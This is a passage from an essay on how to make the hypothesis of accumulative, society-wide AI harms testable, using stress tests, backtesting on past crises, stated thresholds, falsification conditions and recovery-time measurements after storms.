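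Her reply shows that the model is more realistic, but not that it is useful. A simulation with hundreds of uncertain connections could produce almost any result, and a monitor who does not know the threshold cannot say whether a reading is dangerous. Her reply would be stronger if she proposed testing how fragile a system is instead of predicting the path of a crisis. Grid engineers can't predict which storm or fault will come next, but they routinely check whether the grid would survive the loss of its largest power station. Since the 2008 financial crisis, central banks have similarly tested whether banks would survive a hypothetical recession.

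The simulations could be useful in the same way if researchers first tested them on past crises. If a simulated society collapses under the shocks of 2008 or 2020, the model must be wrong, because the real world recovered from both. This check would rule out many versions of a model, but passing it would not prove that a version was right about 2040.

### What a testable version would state

The hypothesis would become testable if its supporters said before the next crisis what they expected to see. They would need to state at least the following:

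- *The outcome.* Collapse could mean, for example, that a country's output stays below half its earlier level for ten years.
- *The background conditions.* Each needs a measure that researchers collect regularly, such as the share of people who trust their neighbours or the number of days a hospital can run without outside power.
- *The size and timing of each link.* A forecast might be that riots begin within two weeks in half of all cities that lose power for longer than ten days.
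- *The threshold.* Supporters should name a level of distrust, unemployment or power loss beyond which damage rises much faster than before.
- *The responses they expect.* These include repairs, government aid and AI-assisted defence, so that nobody can explain a failed forecast afterwards by pointing to a response that anyone could have foreseen.
- *What would change their minds.* If the background conditions grew worse for ten years but societies recovered from shocks as quickly as before, supporters should accept that the hypothesis had become less likely.

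Researchers could test the central claim, that harms interact, without waiting for a global disaster, because storms cause long power cuts somewhere every year. In an invented example, shops and services reopen after similar cuts within 4 days in towns with high trust and high employment, 6 days where only trust is low, and 7 days where only employment is low. If the two effects simply add up, towns with both problems should need 9 days (4 + 2 + 3). If those towns need 15 days, the harms interact. Researchers could collect real figures, as long as they compared enough towns to allow for differences in wealth and storm severity.

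They could also track whether places are taking longer to recover from disruptions. Some systems recover more slowly from small disturbances as they approach a tipping point, and Kasirzadeh cites Marten Scheffer and colleagues (2009) on this kind of warning sign. If AI harms are weakening a society, it should gradually take longer to recover from ordinary storms, strikes and computer failures. A slowdown could have other causes, such as old power lines, and a system can also fail without warning.

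Monitors would have to record which decisions led to which, and in what order, because a count of AI incidents would not be enough to detect harm that builds up across decisions. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* gives the example of an institution that keeps relying on similar AI recommendations, which can reinforce the same bias across many cases. Each decision might look acceptable and so never be entered in an incident database.

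Researchers can't directly test the last link in the scenario, the step to civilizational collapse. They can study storms and regional blackouts to learn whether harms slow a recovery, but outside help always reaches the victims eventually, and no experiment can reproduce a world without it. Engineers can test parts of the problem, for instance by restarting a section of the grid without power from its neighbours.
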